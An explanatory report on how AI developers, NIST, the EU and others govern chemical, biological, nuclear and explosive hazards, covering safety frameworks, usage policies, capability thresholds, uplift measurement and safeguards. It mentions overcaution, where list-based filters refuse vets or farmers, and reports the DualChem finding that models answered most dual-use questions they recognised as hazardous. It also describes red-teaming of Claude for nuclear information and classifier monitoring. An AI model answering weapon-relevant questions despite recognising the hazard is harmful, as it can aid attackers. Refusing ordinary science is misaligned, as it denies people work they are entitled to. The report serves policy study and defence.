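# Industry Standards for AI Safety in Chemical, Biological and Other Hazardous Domains: What Exists and What Is Missing

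## What a standard is, and where AI hazard controls stand

AI safety standards for hazardous domains are the rules AI developers use to decide what their models may explain or do involving dangerous chemicals, pathogens, radioactive material and explosives. People in the field call these domains CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), or CBRNE when they include explosives. The main concern is weapons. A language model that can help a chemistry student plan a synthesis may also be able to help a poisoner, and the developer often can't tell from the question who is asking.

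Most rules for controlling AI hazards come from the companies that have to follow them. Some governments have published guidelines, a few have passed laws, and international standards bodies have written about managing AI in general. People call all of these "standards", although they differ widely in who wrote them, whom they bind and whether anyone outside the company checks compliance.

### From company policy to law

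A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first ones in 2023 and 2024. The company can rewrite its framework, and unless a law or a contract provides otherwise, nobody outside the company has the authority to check whether it follows the framework. Frameworks still matter because they contain much of the field's concrete detail, including the levels of dangerous capability, called capability thresholds, at which a company promises stronger protection.

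Companies also write best-practice papers together, often through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. These papers describe what members do or think developers should do. They are not binding, even on members, and no one checks whether developers follow them.

A government guideline comes from a public agency, usually after public comment. The most important US agency here is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. NIST does not regulate AI companies, and its AI guidelines are voluntary.

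A consensus standard is a document that a recognised standards body has agreed through a formal procedure, with requirements precise enough for an assessor to judge whether an organisation meets them. ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023, is the best-known one for AI. It covers how an organisation manages its AI work. A company can hire a certification body to check whether it conforms. The resulting certificate shows that the company runs a management system, but not that its model withholds any information about nerve agents.

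Laws bind everyone within their scope, and regulators or courts enforce them. The EU's AI Act, which has a voluntary Code of Practice, and California's SB 53 both cover CBRN risks from the most capable models. In practice the categories overlap. A legislature can require a company to publish a safety framework and follow it, which makes a voluntary document closer to binding.

Consensus standards are the least developed kind of AI hazard control. A NIST paper (2026) lists the topics on which people have called most urgently for AI standards, starting with terminology and then testing methods. Because the field still needs agreed terminology, it is some way from agreeing on limits.

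The Frontier AI Safety Commitments fit none of these categories neatly. Sixteen AI companies made them in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, and a few more joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework, to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that point. The commitments are promises to governments, but no government can enforce them. They are also weak on outside scrutiny, because signatories agreed only to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in judging their frameworks.

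The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, counted twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. The count would miss a company that left an older framework unchanged that year, but it puts the scale at about a dozen firms, each with its own document.

### Uplift, dual-use and safeguards

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance with a model over the same person's performance without it. Written as a difference in success rates:

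uplift = (success rate with the model) − (success rate without it)

In an invented example, 20 of 100 novices complete a harmless stand-in for a dangerous laboratory procedure using textbooks and a search engine, and 35 of 100 comparable novices complete it when they also have an AI model. The uplift is 15 percentage points. If the first group had no search engine, the measured uplift would probably be larger, even with the same model. The result therefore depends heavily on the baseline, which sources define differently. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, a news report of October 2026, explains uplift as help beyond what the person already knows. Taken literally, that includes help the person could have got from a library. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) uses a stricter measure, "marginal risk", which compares the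 model with the tools that an attacker already has.

Dual-use means useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Much of chemistry and biology is dual-use, so a ban on dangerous topics would also block a lot of ordinary science. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI built with NIST's AI centre, concentrates on the ambiguous cases. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, told FedScoop that the same process can make a good material or a bad one. Her team had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Even when a model recognised a question as potentially dual-use, it answered in most scenarios. This is Scale's account of its own test, but it suggests that getting a model to recognise a hazard and getting it to act on that recognition are separate problems.

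A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse of a model harder. NIST's examples start with removing hazardous material, such as some biological sequence data, before training. Developers can then train the model to refuse harmful requests, add a classifier (a separate model that labels requests or answers as hazardous), restrict who gets access, and monitor accounts for signs of abuse. NIST warns that safeguards are often brittle and that few techniques exist for judging whether they would work under real conditions.

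### Three problems of control

How well these controls work depends on the kind of model. General-purpose models such as chatbots can do so many things that their developers cannot anticipate every misuse. But developers usually run these models on their own servers, so they can see requests, block answers, close accounts and change the safeguards quickly.

A biological design tool is a specialised model that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological sequences, and chemists have similar tools for molecules. Its input and output may be strings of letters or structures instead of sentences, so the methods that teach a chatbot to decline a request in English don't carry over easily. Someone would have to judge what a designed sequence would do, which is a hard scientific question. These tools also tend to fall outside rules written for chatbots. The NIST guideline applies to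 models with broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and NIST notes that this excludes many smaller, domain-specific models that people can also misuse.

Anyone can download, run and alter the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer loses most of the controls it has over a hosted chatbot. The developer does not see users' requests, cannot stop them from retraining the model, and has no practical way to recall copies. NIST therefore suggests offering a model through a hosted service first, to learn how people use it, and only then considering a release of the weights. After release, the remaining controls are mostly cooperation with the websites that distribute models and any resistance to tampering that the developer trained into the model. A biological design tool can also have open weights, which combines the problems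 of both categories.

When controls on a model are weak, preventing harm depends more on controlling materials. Causing mass harm takes several linked tasks, and a model helps with only some of them. An attacker also needs equipment, ingredients and a means of delivery. NIST acknowledges that existing controls on physical materials may affect the real risk much more than anything in the model. This point is often left out of discussions about chatbot refusals.

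### NIST AI 800-1, the nearest thing to a public procedure

The NIST AI 800-1 guideline comes closer than any company framework to a general procedure that a developer could follow. It covers only deliberate misuse, not accidents, and it addresses cyber-attacks and sexual abuse imagery as well as CBRN weapons. One appendix applies the procedure to chemical and biological misuse and another to cyber misuse. Nuclear and radiological weapons appear among the examples but have no appendix. Explosives have no appendix either.

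NIST set seven objectives and broke them down into twenty practices, each with recommendations and a list of records to keep.

1. Identify potential misuse risk. Before training, the developer looks at comparable models already in use to forecast what the new one will be able to do. It then writes threat profiles: who might misuse the model, what chain of tasks stands between them and the harm, and which of those tasks the model would make easier. For each profile it estimates likelihood and impact. See "Deciding which requests and outputs to restrict".
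2. Plan to manage misuse risk. The developer matches each expected capability to the protections it would call for, and works out beforehand how it will decide on release and what it will do if the protections fall short. See "Setting the capability level that triggers restrictions".
3. Protect the model from unauthorized access. This means guarding the weights against thieves and insiders, and holding off on any model whose safety depends on secrecy until the risk of theft is under control. It is mostly ordinary computer security, for which NIST refers developers to its existing catalogues.
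4. Measure misuse risk. Cheap automated tests come first, since a clear failure on easy tasks is decent evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If they leave doubt, the developer moves on to slower and more realistic tests. A red team (people whose job is to attack the system) tries to get past the safeguards. See "Testing a model and reporting the result".
5. Mitigate misuse risk before deployment. The developer adds safeguards in proportion to the risk, estimates how much risk remains, and then releases the model, narrows the release or delays it. NIST recommends a margin of safety, because attackers keep learning after the release date. See "Blocking hazardous outputs without blocking ordinary science" and, for limits on access and the screening of DNA orders, "Checking users and buyers".
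6. Monitor and respond to misuse. The practices here include automated detection with human review, drills for urgent cases, channels for reports, and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith. See "Detecting and reporting attempted misuse".
7. Disclose misuse risk management practices. The developer publishes a report with each major version, shares threat information with other companies and reports verified incidents in a common format. The sections on testing and on attempted misuse each take up part of this.

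For chemistry and biology, NIST's threat profiles separate states from non-state attackers and sort the latter into three types: an organised violent group with some money, a single person with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. The distinction matters because a model that adds nothing for a trained virologist might still help a novice past a step where novices usually fail. NIST also acknowledges that companies can't develop these profiles alone. Companies know what the model can do, but government agencies hold much of the information about who might want to misuse it.

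The procedure sets no pass mark. Many of the recommendations begin with "consider", developers may substitute other practices, and the decision to release depends on the organisation's own tolerance for risk. Two companies could follow all twenty practices and reach opposite decisions about the same model. The lists of records come closest to a standard, because an assessor could check whether a developer described its tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. But none of the seven objectives makes an outside examination a condition of release. NIST encourages third-party evaluators and hopes they will help work out how audits should run. "Independent checks" covers outside examination, and the sections on common standards, legal duties and the chemical industry's codes discuss where a shared pass mark might come from.

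NIST appears never to have finalized AI 800-1. It released the first draft in July 2024, revised it after comments from more than 70 experts, published the second draft in January 2025 and took comments until March 15. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a database of technology rules, showed no later step as of December 2025. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), the web page for such documents, still listed it as a second public draft in March 2026, but this is weak evidence because nobody had updated the page since January 2025. NIST's pace on other AI documents is more telling. On the day it released the first draft of AI 800-1, it also issued final versions of three documents that had been drafts only since that April, while AI 800-1 has been a draft for more than two years.

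Politics probably explains some of this. The draft drew part of its mandate from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked within days of the draft's publication. The unit that wrote it, then the US AI Safety Institute, has since changed its name twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new wording comes from a September 2026 executive order under which federal agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

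The centre has since turned to narrower documents about measurement. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft, AI 800-2, on tests that run without human participants, with comments due by March 31, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced another draft, SP 2400-801, on November 24, 2026, with comments open until February 22. Guidance on measuring uplift is needed, but it covers roughly the fourth of the seven objectives and does not address what to do about a bad result.

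### The main instruments as of December 2026

| Instrument | Author | Date | Hazards covered | Binding or voluntary | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Each developer | From 2023 | Usually chemical and biological; the rest varies | Voluntary, unless a law requires one | Only if the company invites it or a law provides for it |
| Best-practice papers | Frontier Model Forum | From 2023 | Varies by paper | Voluntary | None |
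| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | 2023 | None in particular | Voluntary | Yes, for certificate holders, but of the management system only |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Companies, with the British and South Korean governments | May 2024 | Severe risks, as each company defines them | Voluntary | None |
| AI 800-1, second draft | NIST | January 2025 | CBRN, cyber-attacks, abusive imagery | Voluntary | None |
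| AI 800-2, draft | NIST | 2026 | None in particular (test methods) | Voluntary | None |
| SP 2400-801, draft | NIST | November 2026 | Uplift (test methods) | Voluntary | None |
| EU AI Act | European Union | 2024 | Systemic risks of the most capable general-purpose models | Binding | Supervision by the EU's AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent experts, for the European Commission | July 2025 | CBRN, among other systemic risks | Voluntary route to meeting the Act | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
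| SB 53 | State of California | 2025 | Catastrophic risks, including CBRN weapons | Binding | State enforcement; no compulsory audit |

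## Deciding which requests and outputs to restrict

Developers have to decide which questions count as hazardous before they can test a model for dangerous knowledge or block anything. They can define hazardous questions by particular substances, by kinds of activity, or by the apparent purpose and level of detail of each request. They can combine these methods, but the rules they publish for users are mostly about activities.

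No public document settles which requests and outputs to restrict. In 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security recommended that the federal government write test questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* reported that it was unclear what this would involve. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the department's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, told FedScoop that the leading AI companies all wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job".

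### Lists of substances and agents

Governments already maintain lists of dangerous chemicals and pathogens that a developer can use. The Chemical Weapons Convention has three schedules of chemicals, which determine what member states must declare and what inspectors can check. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with little or no use outside weapons, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement among more than 40 governments, keeps common export control lists of precursor chemicals, pathogens, toxins and equipment. The United States also has a list of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that laboratories may hold only under federal supervision.

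A list is appealing because anyone can check whether a developer follows it. Two developers who adopted Schedule 1 would restrict the same chemicals, and an outside assessor could test a model on each one.

But governments designed these lists to control materials. *Catching bugs*, a report by the think tank IAPS, explains that laboratories working with select agents must register with a federal agency and accept inspections. Regulators have suspended or revoked at least ten licences since the early 2000s, which IAPS counts as a sign that the programme makes risky behaviour less likely. This works because a vial of anthrax has an owner and a location, which text about anthrax does not. Most such text is probably about cattle, vaccines or history, so a model that refused every question mentioning a listed agent would refuse legitimate questions from users such as vets.

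Lists also leave out a lot. Chlorine, a First World War weapon that industry now uses in enormous quantities, is on none of the Convention's schedules. Lists are also slow to add new agents. Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents during the Cold War, but member states added them to Schedule 1 only in 2019, the year after attackers used one in Salisbury, England. AI tools could widen this gap, because a newly designed protein has no name to look up. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024), a request for public comment, raised the possibility that people could use such models to design agents that evade existing biosecurity measures.

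The Convention addresses this problem with a test of purpose. A toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon if someone intends it for a prohibited purpose, whether or not it appears on a schedule. A developer that copies only the schedules leaves out this test, which is the more important part of the treaty's definition.

### Categories of activity

Usage policies, the rules that customers accept when they use a model, forbid particular uses instead of particular substances. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more detailed on weapons than OpenAI's or Google's, but it has no list of substances. It forbids users to design, synthesise, produce, acquire or deploy biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons or explosive devices, and extends the ban to precursors and delivery mechanisms. Another clause forbids modifying, designing or testing biological or chemical agents to adjust properties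 such as lethality, transmissibility or persistence in the environment.

The clause on modifying agents seems to have expanded. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), an entry on a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded the wording in force in April 2026. In that version, the matching passage mentioned only modifications to evade detection or medical countermeasures. The current policy took effect on November 12, according to ConductAtlas.

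Read literally, the new clause covers much legitimate work. Pesticide chemists adjust lethality and persistence as part of their job, and some vaccine researchers weaken viruses on purpose. Anthropic presumably doesn't mean to ban this work. It tells users that running into a block is not in itself a violation, and some can apply for adjusted safeguards through its Life Sciences Verification Program (see "Checking users and buyers").

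OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, also forbid, in one line, "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE". The company may grant specific partners exceptions case by case.

Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) does not mention CBRN. The closest passage bans helping with illegal activities and gives the example of instructions for making or obtaining illegal or regulated substances. The boundary therefore depends indirectly on lists of regulated substances, which vary by country. Google may also make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons.

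All three companies wrote these policies for users. A customer can learn from them what might get an account closed, but not which details a model will withhold.

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that runs AI benchmarks, uses the same hazard categories to test systems from different companies. One of the 12 categories in its AILuminate test is "indiscriminate weapons", which the AI Alliance's *MLCommons Taxonomy of Hazards* defines as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive (CBRNE) weapons. A working group that included people from Google, Meta, Nvidia and several universities chose the categories by consensus. MLCommons has written more than 24,000 test prompts per language across all the categories and keeps half of them private for the official test. Specialised models label each answer as violating or not, and the tested system receives one of five grades, from Poor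 to Excellent.

AILuminate gives developers a shared name for the domain and a way to compare systems. But Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *AILUMINATE* that version 1.0 tests only single prompts with single answers, so it cannot detect hazards that build up over a conversation.

### Purpose and detail

A reviewer or the model itself still has to decide whether a request belongs to a forbidden category. The decision can depend on the person's apparent purpose and on how close the answer would come to a usable procedure. Pharmacology textbooks, for example, explain how nerve agents affect the body but don't contain production instructions. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* partly accounts for purpose by describing the kinds of users who might send hazardous prompts, and it adds guidelines for judging the answers.

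Users can easily lie about their purpose. Anyone can claim to be a toxicologist, and the model usually has no way to check. Many people also send nearly identical messages, so a decision about how to answer one of them is in effect a policy for all of them. The level of detail in an output is a more reliable basis for restrictions than the user's stated purpose, because the developer can assess it without knowing anything about the user.

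Judgement is hard to audit. Two reviewers, or two versions of the same model, can disagree about the same answer. A model may also judge correctly but fail to act on that judgement, as models often did in Scale AI's DualChem test.

All three methods partly fail when facts that are harmless individually become hazardous in combination. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) gives the example of a nuclear facility. Information about the site's operations, layout and suppliers may be public, and no sensible filter would block a question about any one of them. But a model that gathers and combines this information could help an attacker find a weakness that would otherwise take much more expertise to find. The Forum notes that making such information public may have been less risky when people often had to request it and piece it together by hand.

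### A question about a pesticide

Suppose three people ask how poisonous a common agricultural insecticide is to humans. One is a farmer about to spray it, one is a student taking a toxicology course, and one is an anonymous user who gives no reason.

A model that follows a list treats all three the same way. If the insecticide is listed, the model refuses everyone, including the farmer who already has a drum of it. Otherwise, it answers everyone, including a would-be poisoner.

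If restrictions are based on categories of activity, the model also answers all three, since asking about toxicity is not developing a weapon. But if the anonymous user then asks how to make the product more toxic to people, the request falls under Anthropic's clause on lethality, even though the product is legal and on no list. Read literally, Google's wording covers a farmer who asks how to buy a restricted pesticide, because most countries regulate pesticides and the farmer is asking for access to a regulated substance.

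A model that weighs purpose and detail could tell all three users the hazard class, the symptoms of poisoning, the protective clothing and the first aid, much of which is already on the label. It could also tell the farmer how long to stay out of the field and explain the biological mechanism to the student. It would refuse to help anyone poison a person without being caught, whatever occupation the user claimed. The anonymous user is the hard case, mainly because the lack of a stated reason reveals so little. Most people don't explain why they are asking, and this user may be a parent whose child has just drunk from the bottle.

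Judgement produces the best but least predictable answers in this example. A developer could reasonably keep a short list of restricted agents that hardly anyone needs detailed help with from a chatbot, and use judgement for the much larger range of related requests.

### Coverage by hazard

In comments on a NIST document about generative AI, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) recommended that NIST consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) capabilities separately rather than as a single domain. The amount of guidance also differs by domain. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, a list whose latest entry dates from July 2026, includes five issue briefs with biology in the title but no brief or report specifically about chemistry or explosives.

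| Hazard | Named in Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies | Appendix in NIST AI 800-1 | Frontier Model Forum briefs, reports and updates, by title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Yes | Yes, jointly with chemical | Five, plus one on CBRN testing in several languages |
| Chemical | Yes | Yes, jointly with biological | Only the one on CBRN testing |
| Nuclear | Yes | No | One, plus the one on CBRN testing |
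| Radiological | Yes | No | Only the one on CBRN testing |
| Explosives | Yes | No | None |

**Chemistry** is usually treated as an add-on to biology. The U.S. AI Safety Institute, for instance, put protein design tools, small-molecule design tools and automated laboratories into a single class of "chem-bio" models, though it asked whether one testing method could work for all of them. The two fields differ in important ways. Chemicals cannot reproduce and spread from a small release as pathogens can, so quantities and purchases matter more in chemistry. Many hazardous chemicals are also ordinary industrial goods. DualChem is one of the few works on chemistry alone.

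The **nuclear** domain has one industry document and one working tool. The document, the Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 update, came out of workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP). The participants left out weapon design because they could not assess it without classified information. They looked at civilian sites, where the experts considered the worst outcomes to be theft of weapons-usable material and sabotage that causes a large release of radiation.

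The main finding of the workshops held by the Frontier Model Forum and VCDNP was that an attacker's main obstacle is getting the material, not the knowledge. That makes it difficult to identify nuclear facts that are dangerous in themselves, and the Forum suggested that it may be better to focus on strengthening nuclear facilities than on the models. This conclusion is convenient for the Forum, which is an association of AI companies. VCDNP also concluded that most of the responsibility will fall on the nuclear security community, but it isn't an independent check because it ran the workshops with the Forum. Both want more communication between AI developers and nuclear experts. Secrecy makes this difficult, and without realistic information about threats, a company can't design good tests or set meaningful thresholds.

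Anthropic found a partial way around the secrecy. In August 2025, it announced a classifier built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Agency staff spent a year trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of Anthropic's Claude models. They then listed warning signs that separate questions about weapons from questions about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that let them share it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier and tested it on hundreds of invented prompts, because the agency could not share secrets and the company could not share users' conversations.

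The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These numbers also reveal the make-up of the test. All the errors were missed harmful prompts, so

share of harmful prompts = (1 − 0.962) / (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

Almost three-quarters of the test prompts were harmful, whereas real conversations about nuclear weapons are rare and mostly innocent. If there were 300 prompts in total, about 80 were harmless, and flagging none of them is still statistically compatible with a false-positive rate of nearly 4%. In real traffic, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. A further step, which summarised groups of flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. Anthropic also reports that the classifier correctly flagged test queries from Anthropic's own red team, whose members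 did not know the classifier was running.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a specialist in nuclear safety, dismissed the project as security theatre. She argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. That is a fair objection to any claim that the classifier keeps people from obtaining nuclear weapons. It is a weaker objection to using the classifier for monitoring, because a developer would want to know that someone is trying to design a weapon even if the model can't help. The collaboration also produced a boundary that people with access to the secret information helped to draw, which the usage policies lack.

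**Radiological** hazards get less separate attention. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* includes them in its scope, but the January update concentrates on nuclear material and facilities. The update's argument about access to material may not apply to radiological sources, because hospitals and industrial firms hold them under lighter guard than weapons-grade uranium.

**Explosives** have the least guidance. Anthropic, OpenAI and MLCommons all name them, but there is little other guidance, even though attackers use bombs far more often than chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This is probably because safety frameworks concentrate on weapons that could kill thousands of people at once. Each developer decides for itself how to treat questions about topics such as mining charges or fireworks.

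### Accidents

A chemist who means no harm can still cause an explosion or a leak. While preventing deliberate misuse usually means giving out less information, preventing accidents often means giving out more and making sure it is accurate. For example, a model that refuses to discuss a toxic by-product can't warn a student about it.

Most AI guidance, including NIST AI 800-1, is about misuse. In *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published by the AI policy research organisation GovAI in August 2026, Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman argue for shifting the emphasis towards accidents. They point out that laboratory accidents have long occurred in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes, and that AI is enabling more people to attempt advanced biology. Some of these people will be in what the paper calls a gray zone of hobbyists, poorly funded laboratories and newcomers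 who mean well or whose intentions are unclear, and who work at the edge of normal safety rules or beyond it.

A system for detecting malice may miss gray-zone users, because their purpose can look entirely innocent. Government oversight may miss them too. CSET's *Anticipating Biological Risk*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, found that research oversight in the United States applies mainly to federally funded work. Sudarshan and Hersman argue that biosafety measures such as safety training, containment and the reporting of near misses would reduce accidents and also make unauthorised work easier to notice. They do not want these to replace measures against weapons.

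*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on laboratory safety, using 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic scenarios. The best model, GPT-4o, answered 86.55% of the text-only multiple-choice questions correctly. The models did worse when they had to identify the dangers in a scenario without answer options, and none reached 70%. They were reasonably good at naming common hazards, averaging about 70%, but averaged only 53% on mistakes in how people handle equipment and materials. They found chemistry scenarios harder than biology or physics ones, and were weak on multiple-choice questions about radiation.

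GPT-4o-mini, a small model, had the top score for finding hazards, 67.85%, apparently because it wrote longer lists. When the researchers fixed the number of hazards each model could name, GPT-4o scored higher. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may well do better, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. The gap between recognising a correct answer and noticing a danger unprompted is still worth testing for, because students in a laboratory don't have four answers to choose from. Zhou and colleagues report a University of Notre Dame survey in which more than 10% of graduate researchers were already regularly using language models to design experiments.

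The risk changes when a model controls equipment directly. For what it calls high-risk physical actions, Anthropic requires a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment or a controller independent of the model must enforce limits on quantities such as temperature, pressure and dose. These are among the few rules on accidents in any developer's usage policy, and they leave the choice of limits to the customer.

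GovAI goes further and proposes physical containment standards for self-driving laboratories, in which software plans and runs the experiments. These standards would include conditions under which an experiment must halt for review. Sudarshan and Hersman also propose a central registry of AI-related biological incidents and near misses, and want insurers, funders and investors to take account of biosafety standards. They would have AI developers require a biosafety certificate or similar assurance before giving anyone access to models with high-risk biological capabilities. This requirement might stop an honest hobbyist who lacks proper containment but would pass an identity check.

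## Setting the capability level that triggers restrictions

Once a developer has identified which kinds of help are hazardous, it has to decide how much of that help a model can give before ordinary safeguards are no longer enough. That level is its capability threshold. When a model reaches it, the developer may strengthen safeguards, delay release or halt development.

Companies could set the trigger in at least four ways, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), an issue brief that draws on discussions among member firms and biosafety experts. A risk threshold specifies the likelihood or severity of harm considered unacceptable. It is the most direct measure, but risk estimates are very uncertain. A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to what a model knows about biology.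 An outcome-based threshold describes a scenario, such as a non-expert making a biological weapon, and the developer tests how much the model would contribute to it. For biology, most companies use capability thresholds. Capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely related to it than computing power is.

In December 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve safety policies and found capability thresholds in nine of them. Nine policies had conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) cite METR's count in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* but argue that the thresholds differ too much for outsiders to compare them or to check whether a model has crossed one.

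### The thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The table uses Anthropic's policy of April 2026, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025.

| Threshold | Who gets help | Baseline | Severity | Required response | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds | None in the wording | Chemical or biological weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | A "compelling argument" that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Anthropic has treated it as crossed since Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) |
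| Anthropic CB-2 | Stronger actors, such as moderately resourced teams with experts | None in the wording | Damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | As for CB-1 | Not crossed, in Anthropic's judgement (Mythos 5, June 2026) |
| OpenAI High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats | Adequate safeguards before deployment | OpenAI treats it as reached (GPT-Rosalind-6, October 2026) |
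| OpenAI Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model can do all the work itself | None in the wording | A highly dangerous new threat, or the complete production of a regulated or new biological one | Adequate safeguards during development as well | Not reached, in OpenAI's judgement (GPT-Rosalind-6, October 2026) |
| Google DeepMind CBRN uplift 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | None in the wording | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" | A written safety case that a company governance body accepts before general release | Not reached, in Google's judgement (Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025) |

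The lower thresholds (CB-1, High and CBRN uplift 1) have much in common. The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' frameworks, with slight variations, treat a model as a serious concern when it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The companies disagree more about the upper level. Google has no equivalent to CB-2 or Critical, and OpenAI has not published tests that would show a model reaching Critical in biology.

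Companies that agree on the lower level may still apply it differently, because each qualifies the help a model gives with a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and none of these words has an agreed meaning. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers therefore have to use their own judgement, which makes their results difficult to compare.

The baseline can matter even more. Suppose 10% of novices could complete a task with the tools of 2021, 30% can with last year's freely available models, and 35% can with a new model. The new model's uplift is 25 percentage points measured against 2021, but only 5 measured against what people can already use. If each new model is compared only with the previous one, a series of small steps can add up to a large change without any model crossing the threshold. A fixed baseline year prevents this, but over time it becomes a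 poor measure of how much danger a new release adds. OpenAI still uses 2021. Anthropic's earlier policy used the online resources of 2023, while the wording of CB-1 has no baseline.

The thresholds also cover fewer hazards than the usage policies do. Anthropic's previous thresholds referred to all CBRN weapons, but CB-1 and CB-2 refer only to chemical and biological ones. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. The framework says OpenAI concentrates on biology because the potential harm is greater, and argues that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It has three CBRN tiers, and the upper two repeat the definitions of High and Critical. None of the three companies has a threshold for conventional explosives.

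### Other developers

Amazon, Meta and Microsoft set similar thresholds, at least in the versions the Frontier Model Forum collected in May 2025. Amazon's applies when a model gives a non-expert enough help to "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon", beyond what public research and tools offer. One of Meta's applies when small groups with low or moderate skills can consistently carry out complex laboratory protocols. The words "reliably" and "consistently" mean that a single success would not meet either threshold.

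Microsoft's three levels, medium, high and critical, don't line up with OpenAI's. Microsoft rates a model critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled person to make and deliver a known CBRN weapon, and high if it helps someone with a science education do the same. An OpenAI "novice" has a basic technical background and could plausibly belong in either group, so "High" may not mean the same thing at both companies.

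xAI took a different approach in its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. Its criterion for release was that the system answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biological and chemical weapons. This is easy to check, but it measures the safeguards and not the underlying capability. A very knowledgeable model could pass by refusing, and would become dangerous if someone stole it or found a way past the refusals.

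In China, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a consultancy, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. It covers biological and chemical risks and sets red lines that developers should not cross and yellow lines that serve as early warnings.

### Applying the wording

Anthropic has been unusually open about the difficulty of applying its own thresholds. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the report released with the model in April 2026, says of CB-1 that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes this threshold". Anthropic had more trouble with CB-2, conceding that a very literal reading of the threshold would mean that Opus 4.7 and "many models already" provide significant help to people working on novel weapons. The company said this reading did not match the risks it had in mind and that it expected to revise the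 text.

The same problem came up two months later. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. Anthropic may well be right that the danger it worries about is narrower than CB-2's wording suggests. But if the company can set aside the literal meaning when a model appears to meet it, outsiders cannot show that its judgment was wrong. Earlier versions of the policy also named in advance the tests that would indicate that a model had crossed the threshold. As Anterola and colleagues point out, version 3.2 no longer does, and the decision now rests on the argument Anthropic makes in each system card.

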